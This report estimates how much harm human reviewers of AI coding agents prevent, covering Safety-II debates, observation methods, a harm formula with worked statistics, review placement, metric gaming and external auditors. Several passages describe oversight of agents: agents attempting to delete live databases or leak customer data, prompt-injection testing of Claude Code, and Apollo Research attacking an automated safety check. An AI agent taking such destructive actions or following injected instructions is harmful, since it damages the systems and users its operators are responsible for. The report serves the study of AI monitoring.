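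Finally, Leveson warns that praising operators for their resilience can become a way of blaming them. An organisation that relies on people to rescue a badly designed system can blame the next accident on their failure to adapt. Leveson prefers to design the whole system so that hazards are eliminated or controlled, an approach that Leveson helped to develop and that the paper calls Safety-III. If leaving a valve open is dangerous, for example, engineers can change the system so that an open valve does no harm. For agents, this would mean removing their permission to delete live data instead of praising the reviewer who keeps refusing the deletions.

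Cooper (2020), in *The Emperor has no clothes*, examines the evidence for Safety-II and several related movements together. He found no peer-reviewed study showing that any of them reduces incidents or injuries, even though regulators in several countries had begun to adopt their ideas. Their advocates also offered no practical methods of their own for improving safety, apart from a technique for analysing how variations in a job affect one another. A company that adopts Safety-II would therefore still use conventional methods, and if injuries fell, nobody could tell whether Safety-II or the conventional methods had caused the drop.

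Since 1994, Australia's construction industry has tracked injuries alongside positive measures, which count what companies do to manage safety. According to Cooper, reliable links between positive measures and safety outcomes are rare. A lab that plans to report how many reviewers it has trained or how many checklists they completed therefore has strong reason to doubt that these counts show what its reviewers prevent.

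Cooper also points out that a high success rate can hide a lot of harm. About 125 million Americans were working in 2019, and 5,333 died from injuries at work. If 99.9% had survived, 125,000 would have died. This is a good argument against judging safety by the percentage of things that go right, though advocates of Safety-II don't propose accepting 99.9%.

Another of the paper's arguments is weaker. Cooper contrasts deep-sea fishing skippers, who decide alone and keep fishing in increasingly borderline conditions, with fleets that have formal safety structures and half the rate of fatal incidents. Cooper treats the skippers as an example of resilience engineering, but skippers who keep fishing as the weather gets worse are not good at anticipating trouble. The fleets may also differ from the skippers in many other ways.

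### Replies, and the evidence since

Hollnagel and colleagues had already answered part of this criticism in a 2015 paper. They describe Safety-I and Safety-II as complementary, accept that familiar methods can deal with most adverse events, and advise people to stay alert to the possibility of failure. They also concede that nobody can prove that a precaution is why an accident didn't happen. Leveson finds it frustrating that Hollnagel spends most of his book attacking established practice and then recommends keeping it. Still, if the two approaches are meant to work together, the argument that Safety-II would leave hazards unexamined is much weaker.

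The paper doesn't answer Cooper's demand for evidence. Its advice to choose events to study by frequency rather than severity is also risky for anyone estimating averted harm. Frequent small events are easier to understand, but they may have different causes from rare disasters. A reviewer who is very good at stopping agents from messing up temporary folders may not know how to recognise a data leak.

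Researchers were still working out how to measure resilience in 2026. *Developing a Quantitative Resiliency Approach* (2026) proposes measuring it by extending the methods engineers use to calculate reliability, and describes human operators as the part of a complex system that can add flexibility without making the system less reliable. The paper doesn't show that resilience programmes reduce harm. A lab that adopts Safety-II on present evidence is making a reasonable bet that it will learn something about how its people work, but that evidence doesn't justify telling a regulator that the approach is known to prevent incidents.

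### Watching people review agents

The field's methods can still help show what reviewers do between clicks. An observation study could follow the airline audits, with engineers who know the work watching a random sample of ordinary sessions. The sample should include late hours and the days before a product release, because volunteers who choose when to be watched will probably choose a good day.

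The observers should note what the agent was doing, what the reviewer could see, and what the reviewer did, using codes agreed in advance:

| Ability | What an observer might see | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Anticipate | The engineer gives the agent a copy of the data, or read-only access | The tool may do this by default |
| Monitor | The reviewer opens the script that a command would run, or checks which server it would affect | Looking at a script isn't the same as understanding it |
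| Respond | The reviewer refuses, edits the command or asks a colleague | The original command may have been harmless |
| Learn | After a close call, the engineer removes a standing permission | The engineer may restore it the next day |

Labs should also record the conditions reviewers work in. James Reason suggests a quick method for hospital staff, who rate themselves, the situation and the task from 1 to 3 as sources of error. A tired reviewer (3) who keeps getting interrupted (3) while approving a routine test run (1) would score 7 out of 9, and Reason treats a total of 6 or more as a warning. The scores are rough, but a lab can use them to compare what reviewers do in easy and difficult conditions.

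The codes must keep conduct separate from results. Holbrook and colleagues criticise existing lists of good behaviour in aviation for including actions such as rejecting a takeoff, which is safer in some situations and more dangerous in others. Likewise, refusing a command isn't always good reviewing. A reviewer who reads a script carefully and approves it has done the job well, even if the script later fails for a reason nobody could have seen.

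Two people should code some of the same sessions from screen recordings, without knowing how the sessions ended. Raw agreement can overstate how reliable their coding is. If each coder marks 85% of prompts as having no real check by the reviewer, they would agree on about 75% of prompts by chance. Agreement on 90% of prompts would then score only 0.61 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

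Soon after the session, the observer can replay a few moments and ask the reviewer what they were thinking. The answers can explain a long pause, and they also reveal precautions the reviewer thinks too ordinary to mention unprompted.

Reviewers will be more careful when they are being watched. A lab can measure this effect by comparing their response times under observation with their logged times when nobody is there. If they usually take three seconds per prompt but take nine with an observer beside them, the study is recording more careful work than usual. Reviewers are more likely to behave normally if their managers never see individual results. The lab still needs a confidential code that links each observation to the right log, because Holbrook and colleagues found that aviation's practice of removing identifying details made it hard to combine different kinds of data.

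The most useful comparison is with planted tests. Suppose reviewers face 200 planted commands that run dangerous scripts. They catch 45 of the 60 commands whose scripts they open (75%), but only 14 of the 140 whose scripts they don't open (10%). This suggests that the approval screen should display the script, although reviewers may have opened the scripts that already looked suspicious. The lab can test the idea by showing the script automatically for a random half of requests.

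Observation can also explain differences found in the logs. If one team has far fewer incidents than another with similar work, observers may find that its engineers restrict the agent's access before they start, while the other team relies on approval prompts. The teams' denial rates would not show this difference.

None of this shows how many harms reviewers avert, partly because serious dangers are too rare. If one appears in every 1,000 sessions, observers who watch 500 sessions have a 61% chance of seeing none. Observers also have to step in when they see a reviewer approve something dangerous, such as deleting a live database, and the lab should record the approval as a miss by the reviewer.

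The larger difficulty is that observers see what people did but not what would have happened otherwise. Suppose engineers restrict an agent's access in 30 of 100 observed sessions. The lab could rerun those 30 sessions in an isolated copy of the system with the wider access restored, and perhaps only one would end in damage. The observers would have recorded 30 sensible precautions, but only the reruns would show that these prevented about one harmful event. Even that might not be a benefit of human review, because the engineers might have restricted the agent's access out of good habit, with no reviewer and no prompts. Only a comparison with sessions that had no review could show whether review made the difference.

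## How can a lab combine the measurements into one estimate, and how certain would it be?

A lab needs a value for every term in the formula for averted harm, N × q × c × h × (1 − r) × s + B, and no single method provides them all.

| Term | Best source | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| N, actions reviewed | The approval log | Leaves out actions that skipped review |
| q, share that are dangerous | Confirmed catches plus a random audit of approvals | Auditors miss some dangers too |
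| c, catch rate | Planted tests | Planted items may be easier than real ones |
| h, chance that a caught action would have done harm | Replays, or releasing a few low-risk denials at random | Some harm appears late or outside the lab |
| 1 − r, share that other safeguards would have let through | Running the automated check on the reviewers' catches | There are few catches to run it on |
| s, average severity | Repair records and scored near misses | The worst events are missing from the records |
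| B, effect on conduct | Random comparison of sessions with and without review | Needs a huge number of sessions |

### One year, worked through

Suppose people review a million agent actions in a year, one in 10,000 is dangerous, and 30% of the actions that reviewers catch would have done harm. All three numbers are assumptions. The catch rate of 13.6% comes from Anthropic's study of 1,053 testers, but it is also an assumption that this lab's reviewers do as well as the testers did. Leaving out severity and B for now,

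**1,000,000 × 0.0001 × 0.136 × 0.30 ≈ 4.1 harms averted a year**

Reviewers see 100 dangerous actions and stop about 14, of which about 4 would have done harm. They approve the other 86. If the approved actions are as likely to do harm as the stopped ones, about 26 of them do.

Now suppose an automated reviewer already checks every action. In Anthropic's study, people caught only 6 of the 1,053 dangerous commands that the software would have let through, so

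**1,000,000 × 0.0001 × (6 ÷ 1,053) × 0.30 ≈ 0.17 harms averted a year**

That means a million human reviews a year would prevent roughly one harm every six years that the software wouldn't have stopped.

### Which input matters most?

The lab can vary one input at a time while keeping the others at their central values. As a rough but not unreasonable guess, the true catch rate and h could each be three times higher or lower than assumed, and the base rate ten times higher or lower.

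| Input | Low | High | Harms averted a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate, q | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 0.4 to 41 |
| Catch rate, c | 4.5% | 41% | 1.4 to 12 |
| Chance of harm, h | 10% | 90% | 1.4 to 12 |
| Other safeguards | Automated check | None | 0.17 to 4.1 |

The base rate affects the estimate most. What human review is compared with has the second-largest effect. It changes the estimate 24-fold, although the lab chooses it rather than measuring it.

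To combine the uncertainty in q, c and h, the lab could multiply all the low values together and then all the high ones, but it is unlikely that every guess is wrong in the same direction. If the errors are independent and each range is a 95% range, the combined factor is

**exp(√(ln² 10 + ln² 3 + ln² 3)) ≈ 16**

so the estimate runs from about 0.25 to 66 harms a year. Pinning down the catch rate exactly would narrow this only to between 0.3 and 52. Pinning down the base rate would narrow it to between 0.9 and 19.

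Measuring the base rate takes a lot of reviewing time. With 86 missed dangers among some 970,000 approvals, a random audit would find one for every 11,000 approvals it checked, which is over 900 hours of work at five minutes each. Running an automated check silently over all the approvals and having people read what it flags would take much less time. At the 0.4% false alarm rate that Anthropic measured on its own staff's sessions, they would have to read about 4,000 harmless actions, which is some 330 hours of work. The lab would still need a small random audit of the approvals the check didn't flag, because the check also misses some kinds of danger.

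The lab can also avoid estimating q and c separately by reading the denials and counting the catches directly. If reviewers deny 3% of actions, as Claude Code users do, there are 30,000 denials to read, which takes 500 hours at a minute each. If the lab finds 14 real catches, chance alone gives that count a range of about 8 to 23. After allowing for the uncertainty in h, the estimate runs from about 1 to 14 harms a year, much narrower than the earlier range of 0.25 to 66.

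Two people should confirm each catch, because a labeller who mislabels one in 1,000 harmless denials as dangerous would add 30 false catches to the 14 real ones. The lab can also use the count to check its other inputs. If it finds 200 real catches, the base rate must be at least 2 in 10,000, even if reviewers caught everything.

### What a sample can rule out

The 143 catches among 1,053 testers give a 95% interval of 11.6% to 15.8% for the catch rate. In the worked example, that uncertainty alone would put the answer between 3.5 and 4.7 harms. The six catches that people added to the software are a much smaller count, and give an interval of about 0.06 to 0.37 harms a year.

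Estimates from small test sets are less certain. Anthropic's software missed about 9 of 52 real dangerous actions, or 17%. The interval is roughly 9% to 30%, so a lab that planned around 17% could easily see half as many misses or nearly twice as many. These intervals account only for chance, and the uncertainty about how well either sample represents real work is probably larger.

When a test finds no failures, the rule of three gives an approximate 95% upper bound on the failure rate. If the true rate is p, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives p ≈ 3/n. So 10,000 approved actions without harm are compatible with a true rate of 3 in 10,000, or 300 harms in a million actions. To show that the rate is below 1 in 10,000, the lab needs 30,000 actions without harm.

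The trials have to be independent. Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to test Claude Code against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an agent reads. With the automated check on, none of the 720 attempts succeeded against the newest Claude models. By the rule of three, the upper bound on the success rate is about 0.4%. But the 720 attempts were 72 scenarios run ten times each. If repeating a scenario nearly always gives the same result, the test effectively has only 72 independent trials, and the bound is about 4%.

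Comparing two groups takes far more data. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the harm rate from p₁ to p₂, at the usual 5% significance level, each group needs about

**n = 7.85 × (p₁ + p₂) ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²**

Halving a rate of 1 in 10,000 means p₁ = 0.0001 and p₂ = 0.00005, which gives about 470,000 actions per group. The lab would expect 47 harms in one group and 24 in the other.

Reviewers in the worked example cut harm from 30 to 26 per million actions. Detecting that difference would take about 26 million actions per group, or more than 50 years of this lab's work. With the automated check already running, it would take about 1.7 billion actions per group. A holdout that finds "no significant difference" after a few months is therefore no evidence that review is useless. The lab has to build the estimate from separate measurements because switching review off for some sessions and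 counting the damage would take too long.

### Harms too rare to appear in any sample

So far every harm has counted the same. Suppose instead that an ordinary harm takes 10 hours to repair, but one action in 10 million would leak the entire customer database, doing damage equivalent to 100,000 hours of repair work. An agent in this lab would attempt such a leak about once every ten years.

Without review, the 30 ordinary harms would cause 300 hours of damage a year, and the leak would cause an average of 10,000. If reviewers catch 13.6% of both, they avert about 41 hours of ordinary damage and 1,360 hours of expected damage from the leak. About 97% of the value of review then comes from an event that has a 10% chance of appearing in a given year's records. Even after a year without a leak, the true rate could still be 30 times the assumed one, by the rule of three.

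The catch rate for the leak is just as uncertain, because nobody has seen the lab's reviewers face one. If the leak is subtler than the average planted command, they may catch 2% of such leaks rather than 13.6%.

Here the lab has to ask people who know its systems. It should ask each person separately, so that the most senior person doesn't set everyone's answer, and should ask for a range as well as a best guess. It can also test them on questions with known answers, such as how long the last ten restores took, and give less weight to anyone whose ranges are usually too narrow.

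Bayesian methods combine such judgments with data. The lab states what it believes and how many observations that belief should count as, then updates it with new results. Suppose its experts believe that 30% of caught actions would have done harm, and the lab counts this as 10 observed actions, 3 of them harmful. It then replays 40 caught actions and finds that 10 would have done harm. The new estimate is (3 + 10) ÷ (10 + 40), or 26%, which is close to the 25% in the replays because they count four times as much as the experts' guess.

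For the leak, the experts' estimate would continue to affect the result for decades. If they put the rate at one in 10 million, and the lab gives that estimate the weight of 10 million actions, a year without an attempt lowers the rate only to one in 11 million. Ten such years lower it to one in 20 million. With this method, the lab has to write down where its number came from and is kept from treating one year without an attempt as proof of safety, but it gains no new information about rare events.

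Reporting separate figures for routine and severe harms is clearer than adding them into a single total, which would hide how much of the estimate is guesswork. The figure for routine harms rests mostly on data, while the figure for severe harms rests mostly on judgment and should have a range wide enough to include the views of the experts who disagreed.

### How much review does a target reliability require?

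A lab may prefer to ask how much human review it needs to reach a reliability it has already chosen. Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *READY or Not*, worked this out for 16 AI systems that answered 750 questions about hospital patients' records, such as whether a patient developed a kidney injury after a scan. Each system stated how confident it was. Answers above a confidence threshold went through automatically, and the rest went to a clinician. The reliability of the whole arrangement is

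**share accepted × accuracy of accepted answers + share reviewed × accuracy after review**

GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 5 were almost equally accurate without human review, at 72.8% and 72.5%. To reach the 76% target, people had to review 39.2% of GPT-5.4's answers but only 29.6% of Sonnet 5's, because Sonnet 5's stated confidence was a better guide to which answers were wrong. GPT-5.4 would therefore need about a third more review staff, which a lab could not tell from the accuracy scores alone.

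Chatrath and colleagues chose each threshold on half of the cases and tested it on the other half. A system passed only if the lower end of its confidence interval reached the target. One system, GLM-5.2, scored 76.2% with very little review but failed because the lower end of its interval was 72.5%, below the target. Across a range of targets, 95% of thresholds passed when the researchers aimed five points above the target in the first stage, compared with 46% when they didn't. A lab that picks the policy that met its target with the least review last quarter should likewise expect it to fall short later.

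No clinician reviewed any answers in this study, which assumes that review produces the right answer 90% of the time. That assumption caps reliability at 90%, and even for a target of 85%, every system needed people to review more than 90% of its answers. The paper also gives the lowest reviewer accuracy at which each policy would still pass, which is 68% for Sonnet 5 and 81% for GPT-5.4. The physicians who reviewed the failing heart-sound system got 58% right in the final block, which would be too low for either. That was a harsher test, since all of the advice in the block was wrong, but it shows how much the results depend on the assumed reviewer accuracy.

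A 76% target is also meant for question answering, where all wrong answers count equally. It would be a poor way to judge agents, because some of their errors, such as deleting a database, are much worse than others. Chatrath and colleagues allow for a second constraint on severe losses, such as a limit on the average loss in the worst few per cent of cases. A lab whose live systems are at risk should treat that limit as the main requirement.

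### Review everything, a selected share, or the plans?

At ten seconds per action, a million reviews take about 2,800 hours. Dividing reviewer hours by harms averted gives a break-even severity, in hours of repair per harm. Review saves more time than it takes if the average harm would take longer than that to repair.

| What people review | Reviewer hours | Extra harms averted | Break-even severity |
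|---|---|---|---|
| Every action, with no automated check | 2,800 | 4.1 | 680 hours |
| Every action, on top of an automated check | 2,800 | 0.17 | 16,000 hours |
| The riskiest 1% of what the check allows, at five minutes each | 830 | 0.83 | 1,000 hours |
| 1,600 plans and high-stakes changes, at half an hour each | 800 | 0.45 | 1,800 hours |

The last two rows need further assumptions. The check lets through 11 of the 100 dangerous actions. The third row assumes that half of those 11 are in the riskiest 1% and that people who spend five minutes on each action catch half of the dangerous ones they review. The fourth row assumes that reviewing plans and major changes stops 1.5 of the 11. Nobody has measured these numbers for real agents.

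On these figures, reviewing everything on top of an automated check is hard to justify unless B is large or people are much better at catching severe dangers than ordinary ones. Closely reviewing a selected 1% averts about five times as much harm in less than a third of the time. Harms differ in severity, which favors reviewing plans and high-stakes changes, although this does slightly worse than reviewing the selected 1% if every harm is counted as equally bad. A lost customer table might mean 2,000 hours of lost time, which is above the break-even point, whereas a deleted scratch folder means almost none. That fits Anthropic's advice to keep reviewing major production changes by hand.

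False alarms make the first two options take more time. If reviewers mistakenly deny 3% of a million actions and each denial wastes five minutes, that adds 2,500 hours and nearly doubles the break-even severity. Some of those denials would improve the work for other reasons, so this is probably an overestimate.

Published cost formulas can make review look better than it is. *The Stochastic Gap* (2026) adds up the cost of automated decisions, the extra cost of sending some of them to people, and a penalty for errors in decisions that nobody reviewed. It leaves out errors that a reviewer approves, so if people reviewed everything in the worked example, the total would include no penalty for the 86 dangerous actions they let through.

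*Oversight Has a Capacity* has a similar gap between its penalties, with 1 point for sending a harmless action to a person and 50 for letting the most dangerous kind run unreviewed. Before allowing for tired reviewers, the policy with the lowest total penalty on its 125 difficult actions was to send almost everything to people. The author chose the 50-to-1 ratio, and a lower one would also have favoured less review.

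There is some evidence for moving human reviewers towards checking plans. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) traced 95 failed agent runs back to where the error began. Half of the errors began within the first 18% of the run. Human review could have addressed the error in 33% of the runs, but it was never the most direct remedy. An independent judge that read the evidence the agent had ignored could have addressed it in 74%. An AI model made these judgments from transcripts, and nobody reran the tasks with the controls in place. Most of the runs had failed to answer a question correctly, and hardly any touched a shared system. The study therefore supports checking early, but it can't be used to estimate how many dangerous actions a plan review would stop.

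*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) likewise argues for focusing limited human attention on the riskiest cases, and acknowledges that nearly all of its evidence on oversight predates agents that work for long periods. A lab that moves its reviewers should start with a random half of its teams and plant dangerous items in both halves. The planted items would show fairly quickly whether reviewers catch more under the new arrangement, though a difference in real harm would take decades to appear.

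### How targets corrupt the measure

If a lab rewards people for a higher estimate, they will find it easier to inflate the estimate than to improve safety. With only 14 real catches a year, someone could double the figure by staging 14 more. For each one, they would only have to ask an agent to delete a live database table, reject the deletion and log a catch. The lab can guard against this by having a second person read the original request and remove any catch where the user asked for the dangerous action.

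Planted tests can drift toward easier items without anyone cheating, because obvious items are easier to write and cause fewer arguments about whether they were really dangerous. If obviously destructive commands grew from half of a test to nine-tenths, replacing attempts to reach outside the task, the catch rate of players in the scalex.dev game would rise from 77% to 86%.

Keeping some test items secret helps a lab tell whether performance has improved beyond the items already seen. Anthropic had Apollo Research, an AI safety company, attack its automated check. Apollo shared some of its successful attacks, Anthropic strengthened the check against them, and Apollo then retested it on attacks Anthropic had never had access to. The new version caught about half of the attacks the old one had missed, and missed about 2% of those the old one had caught. If Apollo had retested only with the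 shared attacks, nobody could have told whether the check had improved in general or only against those attacks. A lab can also keep some items secret from its reviewers, and reuse a few of them every year to see whether the test has become easier.

A lab could also inflate its catch rate by granting standing permissions for actions that reviewers usually miss, since this removes those actions from the denominator. The lab should therefore report the total number of dangerous actions that went ahead, reviewed or not, next to the catch rate.

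### Who should run the measurement?

Neither the review team nor the managers who would save money by cutting it should grade its work. But outsiders don't know which of the lab's systems matter or what its engineers consider normal. A sensible division is for an outside group to write the planted items, keep them secret, choose when to use them and draw the random audit samples. The lab's staff can run the replays and estimate repair times, and the outsiders can check a few of the replays and estimates.

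Outside auditors could soon do some of this work at the leading American companies. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic have agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026. By the same date, each company is to form an internal team to monitor model safety and announce a timeline for technical safety controls. Minimum internal standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027. By then, the companies also aim to have held a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance. The White House published these dates on 3 December. The commitments are voluntary and set no date for the auditors to finish their work.

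None of the published commitments mentions measuring what human reviewers catch. An auditor could confirm that a company has an approval process, with a written policy and a complete log, without learning whether anyone reads the prompts.

It is also unclear who will count as an independent auditor. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, points out that the September accord behind these commitments doesn't specify what qualifications auditors need, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. A company could hire the firm that helped design its controls, or agree on a scope narrow enough to leave out the main risks. The gap is real, although Desai runs a firm that sells such assessments and would gain from stricter rules on who may carry them out.

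Government evaluators aren't currently an obvious alternative in the United States. The Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence is meant to be an independent division of the Commerce Department. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reports that its officials were recently asked to report informally to a White House office, which has raised concerns about its independence.

A company that wants a credible figure for its reviewers can arrange most of what that requires in the auditor's contract. The contract should give the auditor the raw approval logs, the right to plant test items without warning, and the right to publish the catch rate and false alarm rate even if they are embarrassing.
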